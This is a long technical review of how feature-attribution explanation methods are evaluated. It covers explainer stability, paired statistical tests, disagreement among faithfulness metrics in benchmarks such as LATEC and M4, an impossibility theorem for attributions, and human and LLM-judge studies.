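Kernel SHAP can give different results for the same model and input. In the credit example, two runs often ranked different features first. Hwang and colleagues separate this variation from the variation between trained models by changing one seed at a time. They either retrain the model with the explainer's settings fixed, or keep the model and draw new reference rows.

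Retraining generally mattered more than the explainer's sampling on the small datasets (392 and 988 people) and less on the large ones (about 45,000). Perhaps more training data makes retrained models more alike, while 100 reference rows are still a small sample. Knowing which source matters more helps users decide whether to stabilise the model or use more compute on the explanation.

Near-tied features can swap ranks while their attributions barely move. Ordinary distance measures can miss these swaps, so Hwang and colleagues also measure changes in rank. They found that summarising the reference rows by clustering made reruns more alike, but could make the attributions less accurate by moving them far from those computed with all the training data.

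Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how far down a ranking the order is reliable. They run an explainer 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution. The separation between two features with distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking is *k-stable* if its top $k$ features are separated by at least a chosen threshold.

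For two normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the separation is $(2\Phi(z)-1)/\Phi(z)$, where $z = \Delta/(2\sigma)$ and $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. If $\Delta = \sigma$, the separation is 0.55, and a single run ranks the two features correctly only 76% of the time, assuming independent errors. Averaging all 50 runs would make the order clear, because the standard error of the difference would fall to $0.2\sigma$. The separation is therefore a measure of how far to trust a single run.

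When the model was a random forest, SHAP's ranking was reliable at least as far down as LIME's for 74% to 100% of inputs, depending on the dataset. DiCE looks for changes to an input that would flip the prediction. Random attributions did at least as well as DiCE for 34% to 96% of inputs.

Conti and colleagues found that SHAP gave practically identical attributions on every run for two of the four datasets. This seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues, but they redrew the reference rows, whereas Conti and colleagues appear to have kept theirs fixed. A claim that an explainer is stable means little unless readers know which source of randomness changed.

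### Changing the input but not the prediction

Explanations should also stay stable when the input changes in ways that don't matter to the model. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) rotated, shifted, brightened or compressed photos, or added noise to them, and compared the attribution maps before and after. They kept only pairs for which the predicted class stayed the same, because an explanation should change when the prediction does. Their score averages structural similarity, rank correlation and the overlap between the two maps' top 100 values. Grad-CAM was the most stable of the four explainers, and rotations and shifts caused more instability than changes in brightness or noise.

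The filter is sensible, but the published figures for how many pairs passed it are inconsistent. The reported average on ImageNet is that 63.3% of pairs kept their prediction, but even the highest rates reported for the five changes, including 0.6% for shifts and 9.0% for brightness, average only 41%. At least one set of figures must be wrong, so the stability scores may come from a different selection of images than the paper describes.

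The scores also penalise correct behaviour. If the object moves 20 pixels, a faithful map should move with it, but Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare the maps without realigning them. This favours Grad-CAM, whose cells on ResNet-50 are 32 pixels wide. They also point out that a perfectly stable explainer can still highlight irrelevant features every time.

### Testing the difference between two explainers

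One explainer's lead over another is convincing only if it is large compared with the variation between runs. Suppose explainer A truly scores 0.03 higher than B on average, but each score varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. B would then win about a third of single comparisons, and each explainer would need around 22 runs for the lead to be twice its standard error. Results can be just as misleading when a single random draw decides which features to test, as in the sparse-autoencoder study.

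Inputs vary too, and *paired* tests deal with this by comparing the explainers on each input separately. Suppose both explainers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across images and a correlation of 0.9, because some images are easy for both. The standard deviation of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.09.$$

With 100 images, a lead of 0.03 is 3.4 standard errors in a paired test but 1.1 in an unpaired test.

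*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) compares explainers with a paired Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size and doesn't require them to follow a normal distribution. It runs the test across subjects because faithfulness can differ from person to person, so variation between seeds alone would understate the uncertainty. Variation between inputs alone would understate it too, because ten thousand images explained on one trained network give a precise result for that network but don't show whether the result would hold after retraining.

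An interval shows how large the difference between two methods might be, which a p-value doesn't. In one comparison of two explainers on 1,480 images, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) reports a difference in insertion scores of 0.009, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.013. The p-value is below one in a million, but the effect size is only 0.13 standard deviations. With enough images, even a difference too small to matter becomes statistically significant.

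That p-value also needs correction because the paper makes many comparisons. The paper's corrected values match Holm's method for 96 tests, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 96, the next by 95, and so on. Without correction, 96 tests of truly equal explainers would produce about five "significant" differences at the 5% level. The correction raises the p-value for insertion to 0.00004, so the small difference remains significant.

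Control rankings can supply a p-value directly. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compares attributions with a map of which genes regulate which. It then scrambles the map 999 times, keeping each gene's number of connections, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of scrambled maps that score at least as well}}{1000}.$$

The smallest possible value is 0.001. With only five controls it would be 1/6, so no result could reach the usual 5% threshold.

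A statistically significant result can still come from a biased test. The genotype study uses two tests to compare its new explainer with others. The first changes gene variants one at a time, which favours explainers that score variants independently. The second moves each altered genotype to the nearest real one, which favours the new explainer. The study reports both results but relies mainly on the first test, which is biased against the new explainer.

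## Do the evaluation metrics agree on which method is best?

The metrics mostly disagree on which method is best. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They report that the field has no consensus on which metrics to use. Several teams have run many metrics on the same explanations, and in each study the best method depended on the metric.

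Li and colleagues' M4 benchmark covers nine image classifiers and five language models. It includes MoRF, ABPC and infidelity, plus two scores that don't depend on removing features. For *SynScore*, they retrain the classifier on photos with painted patches that determine the label, then check whether the attributions fall on the patches. For *PScore*, they average an explainer's maps over all the models and measure how closely one model's map resembles that average. An explainer that only traced edges would produce the same map for every model and get a perfect PScore, so a high PScore is weak evidence of faithfulness.

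Li and colleagues correlated the metrics over all pairs of model and explainer. PScore had the strongest correlations, at 0.58 with ABPC and −0.59 with infidelity (negative means agreement here, because lower infidelity is better). MoRF correlated with ABPC at only 0.29, although ABPC includes MoRF, and hardly at all with PScore or infidelity. Edin and colleagues showed that even perfect explanations get different removal scores on different models, so these correlations partly reflect differences between the models.

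### Seventeen explainers and twenty metrics

Klein, Lüth and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). It has 17 explainers and 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to small input changes, and three measure complexity, with better scores for maps that concentrate on few features. They used nine datasets of images, 3D medical scans and 3D point clouds, with three types of network for each kind of data.

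The table shows some of the faithfulness results on images, ranked from 1 (best) to 17. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs, and DeepSHAP does the same for DeepLIFT. Attention LRP combines relevance propagation with a transformer's attention weights.

| Explainer | Average rank | Standard deviation | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 3.1 | 1 (monotonicity) | 12 (infidelity) |
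| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1 (insertion) | 11 (sufficiency, infidelity) |
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 3.9 | 3 (two metrics) | 15 (ROAD) |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1 (deletion) | 13 (two metrics) |
| Attention LRP | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1 (three metrics) | 17 (sufficiency) |
| Guided backpropagation | 7.6 | 5.3 | 1 (two metrics) | 17 (ROAD) |
| LRP | 12.5 | 4.0 | 1 (sufficiency) | 16 (ROAD) |
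| LIME | 14.7 | 2.9 | 9 (sufficiency) | 17 (five metrics) |

Even tests that look almost the same can disagree. Across the published ranks of all 17 explainers, deletion has a rank correlation of 0.81 with insertion but −0.18 with ROAD, which differs from deletion mainly in how it fills in the removed pixels.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics' ranks for an explainer were less scattered than random ranks. For faithfulness on images, the ranks were less scattered in 44% of cases on average. This was always true for Expected Gradients and never for occlusion. With only 11 metrics, the test misses many real differences, so the ranks in the other 56% of cases aren't necessarily random. The amount of scatter is easier to interpret. On the two convolutional networks, where 14 of the explainers can run, the ranks had an average standard deviation of about 3.3, compared with 4.0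 for random ranks.

The three complexity metrics, by contrast, agreed every time. But metrics, like explainers, can agree because they share a flaw, and Klein and colleagues distrust this result. All three metrics treat each pixel separately, so a compact Grad-CAM blob scores as more complex than the scattered specks LRP produces.

### Do rankings carry over to other data and models?

Klein and colleagues conclude that rankings mostly carry over between datasets and architectures for the same kind of input, but two other studies from 2024 reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

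Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, compared eight explainers on 13 combinations of dataset and convolutional network. They removed pixels in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, for a total of 26 test cases. They called two rankings strongly correlated if Spearman's correlation exceeded 0.8:

- When only the network changed, 2 of 18 comparisons passed.
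- When only the dataset changed, 5 of 18 passed.
- When only the removal order changed, none of 9 passed.

The threshold is strict for eight explainers, because moving one by four places lowers the correlation to 0.76. Still, a shift of four places out of eight changes whether one would recommend that explainer. Filling the removed pixels with ROAD's method didn't help in the four cases that Duan and colleagues tried.

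For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite photos, the ranking of the explainers hardly changed between training epochs 100, 150 and 200. This suggests that noise in the test doesn't explain the larger shifts. But all the checkpoints came from one training run, so the result doesn't show whether a network retrained from a new random start would give the same ranking.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, applied 14 metrics to eight image datasets, from small handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. They compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT in detail because DeepSHAP takes much more compute. DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most metrics, but DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of the digit images by almost every metric. The results of the sanity check with random weights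 also depended on the dataset. XRAI, a region-based method, passed on the digits, as its inventors had reported, but failed on other datasets.

The studies differ partly in what they compare. Duan and colleagues used only removal tests, and all eight of their explainers rely on gradients or backward passes, so the scores may be close together and the rankings may change easily. Klein and colleagues included explainers such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, which did badly on nearly every image metric. A few methods that consistently score badly can make whole rankings look stable even if the order at the top keeps changing. The ranking of the leading methods is therefore probably less stable than LATEC suggests.

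The kind of input affects a method's rank more than the dataset does. LIME's average faithfulness rank was 14.7 of 17 on images but 5.2 of 14 on point clouds, where it was the best of any method. Klein and colleagues note that point clouds have fewer dimensions and that LIME's results on images also depend on how the user divides the picture into regions. Both are plausible reasons for the difference, since LIME estimates every weight from a limited number of samples.

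LIME also did well on film reviews in M4. Li and colleagues combined their metrics into one score per explainer. LIME came first on two of the five language models, Integrated Gradients on two, and BT, an explainer designed for transformers, on one. A version of BT came first on all four vision transformers. SmoothGrad came last on all five language models. Li and colleagues suspect that the noise it adds to word embeddings is hard to tune. They also warn that LIME's method partly overlaps with MoRF and ABPC, which may raise its scores.

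These language models are small by current standards, and they only classify text. Researchers can also ask newer models which features they used. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), Teofili, Firmani and colleagues tested such self-explanations on three large language models and ten datasets. The models had to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. Their self-explanations changed with the wording of the prompt, had low faithfulness scores and often didn't match the changes to the records that would have flipped the answer.

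Separate explainers did significantly better but needed too much compute for routine use with such models. Teofili and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid, Ellmer, that uses the self-explanation to guide a separate explainer's search. Ellmer's explanations were nearly as good as those of the separate explainers and took as little as a tenth of the compute. Separate explainers query the model about altered records, so a test that also alters the input may favour them somewhat, but that advantage can't explain why the self-explanations changed with the prompt.

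### What averages hide

Because single metrics disagree, benchmarks often report an average. In the LATEC results for images, Integrated Gradients and attention LRP have the same average rank, 7.5, and the same median, 6. But attention LRP ranks first by three metrics and 16th or 17th by three others, while Integrated Gradients is more often in the middle. Klein and colleagues therefore report the standard deviation beside the average. The comparison isn't quite even, because attention LRP runs only on transformers, so its ranks come from one of the three architectures.

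An average can also hide a fault in the data. In LATEC's results for 3D scans, three of the 11 faithfulness metrics produce identical rankings of the 17 explainers, and most of these ranks follow the order in which the paper lists the explainers. The scores were probably tied or missing, so the sorting program kept the original order. With all 11 metrics, gradient times input has the best average rank (5.8) and DeepLIFT has 7.2. Without these three metrics, DeepLIFT leads with 5.0, followed by Expected Gradients with 5.5 and gradient times input with 5.75.

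Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it "consistently" ranks among the best for faithfulness and robustness. Their tables support this for images. On point clouds, however, its average rank among the 14 explainers was 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for robustness, and about half of them did better on each.

M4's combined score can also let a negligible difference on one metric decide which method ranks first. For each model, Li and colleagues convert every metric to standard deviations from the mean, reverse the sign of infidelity and add up the results. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM ranks first with 1.2, ahead of Integrated Gradients (−0.54) and SmoothGrad (−0.67). The three methods' SynScores were all nearly perfect, at 1.000, 0.999 and 0.998, but standardising turned that 0.002 range into about 2.4 standard deviations. Without SynScore, the totals recalculated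 from the published figures are about 0.5 for SmoothGrad, 0.0 for Grad-CAM and −0.5 for Integrated Gradients.

Duan and colleagues combine their 26 rankings into a single score, $\kappa$, based on how often one explainer outranks another:

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \ln\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is the share of test cases in which explainer $p$ outranks $q$. Gradient times input comes first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Deconvolution is last with −3.97. The lead of 0.25 at the top corresponds to winning about 56% of the cases, or roughly 15 of 26. Two equally good explainers would produce a split at least that uneven more than half of the time, even if the 26 cases were independent. The distance to deconvolution is far too large for chance.

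Averaging over many cases also can't remove a bias that all the cases share. Duan and colleagues hope that the bias from masking will partly cancel out across more varied tests, but that will happen only if the bias favours different explainers in different cases. Their top three explainers all multiply by the input or by its difference from a reference. If the tests set removed pixels to the same reference, the bias could favour all three every time.

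### How to test a metric

One way to evaluate a metric is to ask whether it ranks explainers the same way on every image. Gevaert and colleagues measure this with *Krippendorff's alpha*, a statistic from psychology for how well raters agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here the images are the raters, $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between their rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An $\alpha$ of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. If disagreement is measured by squared differences in rank, $\alpha$ is close to the average rank correlation between pairs of images.

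Most metrics had low values, and no faithfulness metric was the most consistent on all datasets. In a trial run on ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues discarded metrics with $\alpha$ below 0.3. This cutoff makes sense for someone who wants to rank explainers on one image, but it is needlessly strict for averages over many. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average ranking over $n$ images has a reliability of

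$$\frac{n\alpha}{1 + (n-1)\alpha}.$$

With 256 images, the reliability is 0.99 for $\alpha = 0.3$ and 0.93 for $\alpha = 0.05$. A metric can therefore be nearly useless for a single image yet give a very repeatable ranking for a dataset. Repeatability doesn't show that the ranking is right, since a biased metric can repeat the same error on every image.

A metric should also distinguish a real explanation from a random one. Shanklin and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Chan, Kong and Guanqing that compares metrics by how often they score faithful explanations above random ones. Gevaert and colleagues compared each explainer with a random map on the same images. On the digits, most explainers beat the random map by nearly every metric. On larger images, explainers with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, XRAI and LIME, did better by some metrics, while those with fine-grained maps, such as DeepLIFT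 and DeepSHAP, did better by others.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues made the test harder by adding three dummy explainers to nine real ones. One dummy produces random values, another is an edge filter, and the third always draws the same round blob in the centre of the image. They computed 14 metrics on 2,000 ImageNet photos with two networks and on 2,000 small CIFAR-10 photos with one network.

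None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummies low. On ResNet-50, two removal tests ranked the random map highly. One metric, which measures how steadily the score rises as features are added back, ranked the blob best or worst depending on the dataset.

The random map's success is the most damaging result because the map contains no information. This result fits the earlier M4 finding that removing scattered random pixels lowers the score almost as much as removing Grad-CAM's top pixels. But a good rank for the central blob would not necessarily be a mistake. Photographers tend to put the subject in the centre, so the blob may cover many of the pixels that a network uses.

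The dummies also show why a high robustness score is not evidence of faithfulness. The blob scored best on two of the three robustness metrics, as it should, because it never changes. The edge filter scored among the best on the third, which Stassin and colleagues consider a fault in the metric because edges do respond to small changes in the image.

Metrics that are supposed to measure the same thing should give similar results. Stassin and colleagues found that average and maximum sensitivity to small perturbations had Kendall correlations of 0.88 to 1.0, so one of them is probably enough. But no pair of faithfulness metrics correlated significantly in all three settings. Changing only a faithfulness metric's replacement value, for example from black to white, could lower the correlation between the two versions to below 0.2. A patch-based removal test was the exception, with correlations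 above 0.85 throughout.

Gevaert and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. On ImageNet, their versions of the deletion test with constant, blurred and random replacements correlated at 0.75 to 0.87. They also conclude that removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first give largely redundant information, while Duan and colleagues found no strong agreement between the two orders. But Gevaert and colleagues appear to calculate each correlation over images, one explainer at a time, and then average over explainers. This shows whether two metrics give high scores to the same images, but not whether they rank explainers alike, which is what Stassin, Duan and their colleagues measured and what someone choosing an explainer needs to know. Gevaert and colleagues also removed at most 15% of the pixels, which limits the damage any replacement can do.

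Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, judge metrics by principles instead of correlations. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons. A metric should let the best explanation vary with the input and the model, and should ignore how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. They argue that PGI and PGU fail the last requirement, and that a tester could define PGI's perturbations so that SHAP or LIME gets a perfect score.

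Their own metric, AXE, takes the explanation's top features, finds the data points most similar to the input on those features alone, and checks whether the model's outputs for these neighbours predict its output for the input. It never alters an input. In their tests, AXE detected every case in which a discriminatory model had been designed to fool explainers by giving unbiased outputs on unrealistic inputs.

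AXE also has a weakness: it rewards features that predict the model's output, whether or not the model uses them. Suppose a model uses only income, and postcode determines income exactly in the data. An explanation that names only postcode would score as well as one that names income. Choosing AXE therefore means taking a side in the dispute over whether conditional or interventional SHAP is right about how to credit features that duplicate the ones a model uses.

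### Faulty metrics or different questions?

Shanklin and colleagues attribute most of the conflicts between metrics to choices that the word "faithfulness" leaves open. Another possible explanation is that the metrics are bad, and they quote an earlier study's conclusion that some of them "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

They call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if, for at least one model, one input and one pair of explanations, one metric scores the first explanation strictly better and the other scores the second strictly better. They prove this for every pairing of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The film review with two redundant words is an example for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A single reversal is enough to meet the definition, so the proof doesn't show how often two metrics conflict in practice, which the benchmarks do measure.

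Shanklin and colleagues then describe a metric by three components, in what they call the *faithfulness functional*:

$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\big[\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\big].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the score being explained. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs the tester compares with $x$. The assessment $\ell$ measures how well the model's response in each comparison $\omega$ fits the explanation. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines these measurements into one number, usually by averaging. A *specification* $\Sigma$ is a choice of $\nu$, $\ell$ and $\mathcal{A}$.

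To keep the components separate, the tester can't use the model's responses to pick the comparisons, and the assessment can use only the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. Raising the value of any comparison must never lower the total. A reconstruction of an existing metric must rank every pair of explanations as the original does. The table describes three of their eight reconstructions in words, along with AXE, which isn't one of the eight but also fits.

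| Metric | Compared inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | the attributions predict the change in score | average |
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the top features | the score falls | none needed |
| PGU | noise on all but the top features | the score stays the same | average |
| AXE | real data points with similar top features | the model gives the same output | majority |

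The columns make it easier to see that choosing a metric means choosing how to interpret an explanation. Comprehensiveness and PGU, for instance, measure different properties. Comprehensiveness tests whether the model needs the features the explanation marks as important, and PGU tests whether it can ignore the others.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, metrics could disagree for three reasons. People might have rival concepts of faithfulness, share a concept but specify it differently, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They argue that the second reason fits best. All eight metrics are based on the model's scores, so they share a standard of accuracy. Each reconstruction reproduces its metric's ranking exactly, so the metrics define different quantities instead of estimating one quantity badly.

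They also give an argument that doesn't depend on the reconstructions. Only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and a list of highlighted words isn't one. It could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that the words alone would support the prediction. Requiring accuracy doesn't determine which meaning is intended, so that has to be inferred from the purpose of the explanation.

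This second argument seems right, and is enough to explain why comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict. The argument from the reconstructions is weaker. The rules admit only metrics that compare the model's scores on different inputs, so it isn't surprising that these metrics share that standard. The rules exclude any metric based on the rival view that an explanation is faithful only if it matches the network's internal computation, and they also exclude retraining tests such as ROAR.

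Exact reconstruction doesn't rule out measurement error either. We can describe exactly what a badly calibrated thermometer does, but it still measures temperature badly. Whether a metric has measurement error depends on whether its formula defines the quantity users care about. Hardly anyone who asks which pixels a classifier used wants to know which pixels do the most damage when painted black. If painting pixels black is only a way to remove information, then a ranking that changes when they are painted white contains an error. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement may be part of the specification in some settings and a source of error in others.

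The benchmarks contain both kinds of conflict. Removing the most relevant pixels first tests a different claim from removing the least relevant first, so the two tests can rank explainers differently without either being wrong. Deletion and ROAD test nearly the same claim, so their correlation of −0.18 in LATEC is hard to explain except by the way they fill in removed pixels. The random map's good ranks also look like a fault, because nobody has a reason to want an explanation that shows only that removing certain pixels lowers the score, even if the metric measures that accurately.

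When metrics test different claims, the tester needs to choose the claim that fits the explanation's use, because averaging the metrics only makes the result harder to interpret. If the metrics test the same claim and still disagree, better replacements or larger samples may help, and averaging may be reasonable if the metrics' errors differ.

### An impossibility theorem

Some conflicts would remain even if every metric were flawless, because an attribution can lack the information that a question requires. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who sees an attribution and wants to infer how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising a feature slightly would raise the score. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

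- The explainer is complete, so the attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average score over the reference inputs.
- It is linear. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The possible models include piecewise linear functions with enough bends, as they do for moderately large relu networks.
- The reference inputs don't all lie in the small neighbourhood that the question is about.

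Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP meet the first two. Let $F_1$ be the models that have the behaviour in question, $F_0$ those that have the opposite behaviour, and $h(\phi)$ the probability that the user decides for $F_1$ after seeing attribution $\phi$. Then, for every decision rule $h$,

$$\inf_{f \in F_1} h(\phi_f) \;+\; \inf_{f \in F_0} \big(1 - h(\phi_f)\big) \;\le\; 1.$$

The two terms are the user's chances of being right in the worst case of each kind. If the user ignores the attribution and chooses $F_1$ with a fixed probability $p$, the terms add up to $p + (1-p) = 1$. Using the attribution cannot raise this sum above 1.

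A model with one feature shows why. Take the input $x = 2$ and the reference 0, and compare

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x), \qquad g(x) = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1).$$

Both models output a score of 0 at the reference and 2 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 2 for each. But at $x = 2$, $f$ has slope $+1$ and $g$ has slope $-1$. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell the two models apart, so must answer the same way for both. If the user says "raising the feature raises the score" with probability $p$, the answer is right with probability $p$ for $f$ and $1-p$ for $g$.

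If there are more features, one can repeat the construction for each feature separately because of linearity. If there are many reference inputs, one also adjusts the function far from $x$ to keep its average score unchanged.

The theorem describes the worst case. If trained networks rarely behave like $g$, a positive attribution could still be a useful hint. The hint becomes reliable if the models are restricted enough. For example, if the score can only rise or only fall as the feature increases, then $g$ is impossible, and a positive attribution at an input above the reference means that the score rises with the feature.

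The theorem also doesn't cover explainers that aren't complete. The plain gradient, for example, distinguishes $f$ from $g$. Running the model again at $x = 2.1$ does too, and Bilodeau and colleagues stress that once a user has a concrete question, querying the model repeatedly can work better than many complex explainers.

The attribution of 2 isn't wrong either, because it equals the change in the score between the reference and the input. It would get a perfect rating for both models under a metric that sets the feature back to 0. A metric that changes the feature slightly would show that the attribution predicts the wrong direction for $g$. Improving either metric would not make them agree.

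## Do metric scores predict whether explanations help people?

The metrics described so far measure how attributions relate to a model. Studies with people measure whether they like an explanation, can predict the model's output from it, or make better decisions with it. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary explainer, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would improve people's decisions without describing how the model works.

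### Word lists and object boxes

Some validations use labels that people made earlier instead of recruiting participants. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026) validated a metric they call the EPC score this way in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, so the study had no participants despite the "human-centered" in its title.

Let $A_k$ be the model's accuracy after the tester blanks out the lowest-ranked $k$% of features, and $B_k$ its accuracy when only those features remain. Then

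$$\mathrm{EPC}(k) = \frac{k}{100}\cdot\frac{A_k - B_k}{A_0}.$$

An ideal ranking keeps $A_k$ at the original accuracy $A_0$ and reduces $B_k$ to zero, which gives $k/100$. The EPC score is the area under the real curve divided by the area under the ideal curve.

For film reviews, Oliva and Lago-Fernández scored each word by how often an explainer ranked it among a review's five highest attributions, minus how often it ranked it among the five lowest. They correlated these scores with AFINN, a list of words that people rated from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). For 100 photos, they measured how much of the top-ranked 1% of each photo fell inside a box people had drawn around the main object.

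| Explainer | Reviews: EPC score | Reviews: correlation with AFINN | Photos: EPC score, blur | Photos: EPC score, zeros | Photos: share inside box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients, one step | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.68 | −0.05 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| LRP | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.71 |
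| Grad-CAM | | | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

On reviews, the two measures rank the explainers identically. But one-step Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are the same method there, so only three explainers are distinct, and two rankings of three would match by chance one time in six. The correlations also exclude words with scores between −0.25 and 0.25. Excluding middle scores tends to raise a correlation, and the cutoff affects explainers differently because the highest word score was 1.0 for Integrated Gradients but only 0.52 for gradient times input.

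On photos, the rank correlation between the EPC score and the share inside the box is 0.9 when the replacement is blurring and −0.46 when it is zeros. Oliva and Lago-Fernández prefer blurring because zeros leave isolated specks that disrupt the classifier. That is reasonable, but blurring may favour Integrated Gradients. The one-step version of Integrated Gradients matches gradient times input under zeros but not under blurring, which suggests that it used the blurred photo as its reference, as the test did.

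Agreement with the labels measures plausibility. The top word for Integrated Gradients was "7", probably from ratings such as "7/10", but "7" is neutral under AFINN. In one photo of a parachutist, Grad-CAM's top pixels were all in the sky, outside the box, yet the model's confidence in the right class was 96% with only those pixels. In a photo of a building at sunset, 91% of Grad-CAM's top pixels were inside the box, but the model's confidence with only those pixels was 4%. Oliva and Lago-Fernández conclude that locating the object and being faithful are different goals.

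### Language models as judges

In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability (how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step) and faithfulness. They assigned the model four roles, from machine-learning developer to end user, and collected 17,252 sets of ratings.

To check these ratings, they recruited 48 people online. Each person rated six explanations of a prediction about whether one telecoms customer would leave. The main comparison used the four explanations without plots, two from SHAP and two from DiCE, which looks for changes that would flip a prediction. Averaging over people and over roles gave 32 pairs of ratings, one for each combination of explanation and quality. The rank correlation between the paired ratings was 0.693.

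Much of this correlation could come from differences between the qualities. Across the whole study, GPT-5.4's scores averaged 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also rate clarity higher than actionability, a judge's scores could correlate well with theirs without distinguishing good explanations from bad ones. Within single qualities, the correlation was 0.8 for faithfulness, 0.389 for clarity and −0.894 for actionability. Each of these is based on only four explanations, and two random orders of four items correlate at 0.8 or more one time in six.

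Even if a judge matched the participants' ratings perfectly, that wouldn't establish that its faithfulness ratings are correct. The participants saw the explanation but couldn't test how the model responded to other inputs, so they could only rate how faithful the explanation seemed. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with a removal test and found a correlation of −0.127.

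The ratings correlated much more strongly with how stable an explainer's rankings were (0.749). Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues caution that this may be partly because SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. The prompt also named the explainer, and the choice of explainer accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings. GPT-5.4 may therefore have rated SHAP highly because of its reputation. Giving the model random attributions labelled "SHAP" would test this.

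Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using language-model judges to screen large numbers of explanations, but not to replace human studies. The evidence supports at most this screening use, and only for qualities that people can judge by looking at an explanation.

### Belief bias

Asking people to predict the model's output is a more demanding test than asking for ratings, but people can predict correctly without using the explanation. If the model is usually right, they can answer the question themselves and assume the model gives the same answer.

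*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) connects this to *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. For example, "all birds are animals and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats.

Their experiment used BERT models, which are now outdated, to answer questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. One model was fairly accurate, while the other had instead learned to answer with the first occurrence of the question's last word. Some passages also contained a distracting sentence that misleads models but not people. The 123 participants saw either the ten words with the largest attributions or no explanation, then predicted the model's answer. They saw the real answer after each question,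 and the analysis excluded each person's first 15 of 35 questions as practice. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Model and passage | No explanation | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, original | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Accurate model, distracting sentence | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Silly rule, original | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Silly rule, distracting sentence | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

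A study that tested only the condition in the first row, as earlier studies typically did, would have favoured Integrated Gradients. But plain gradients did better with the silly rule. Participants without explanations never worked out the rule. On the original passages, they chose the true answer 48% of the time and the model's answer 16% of the time.

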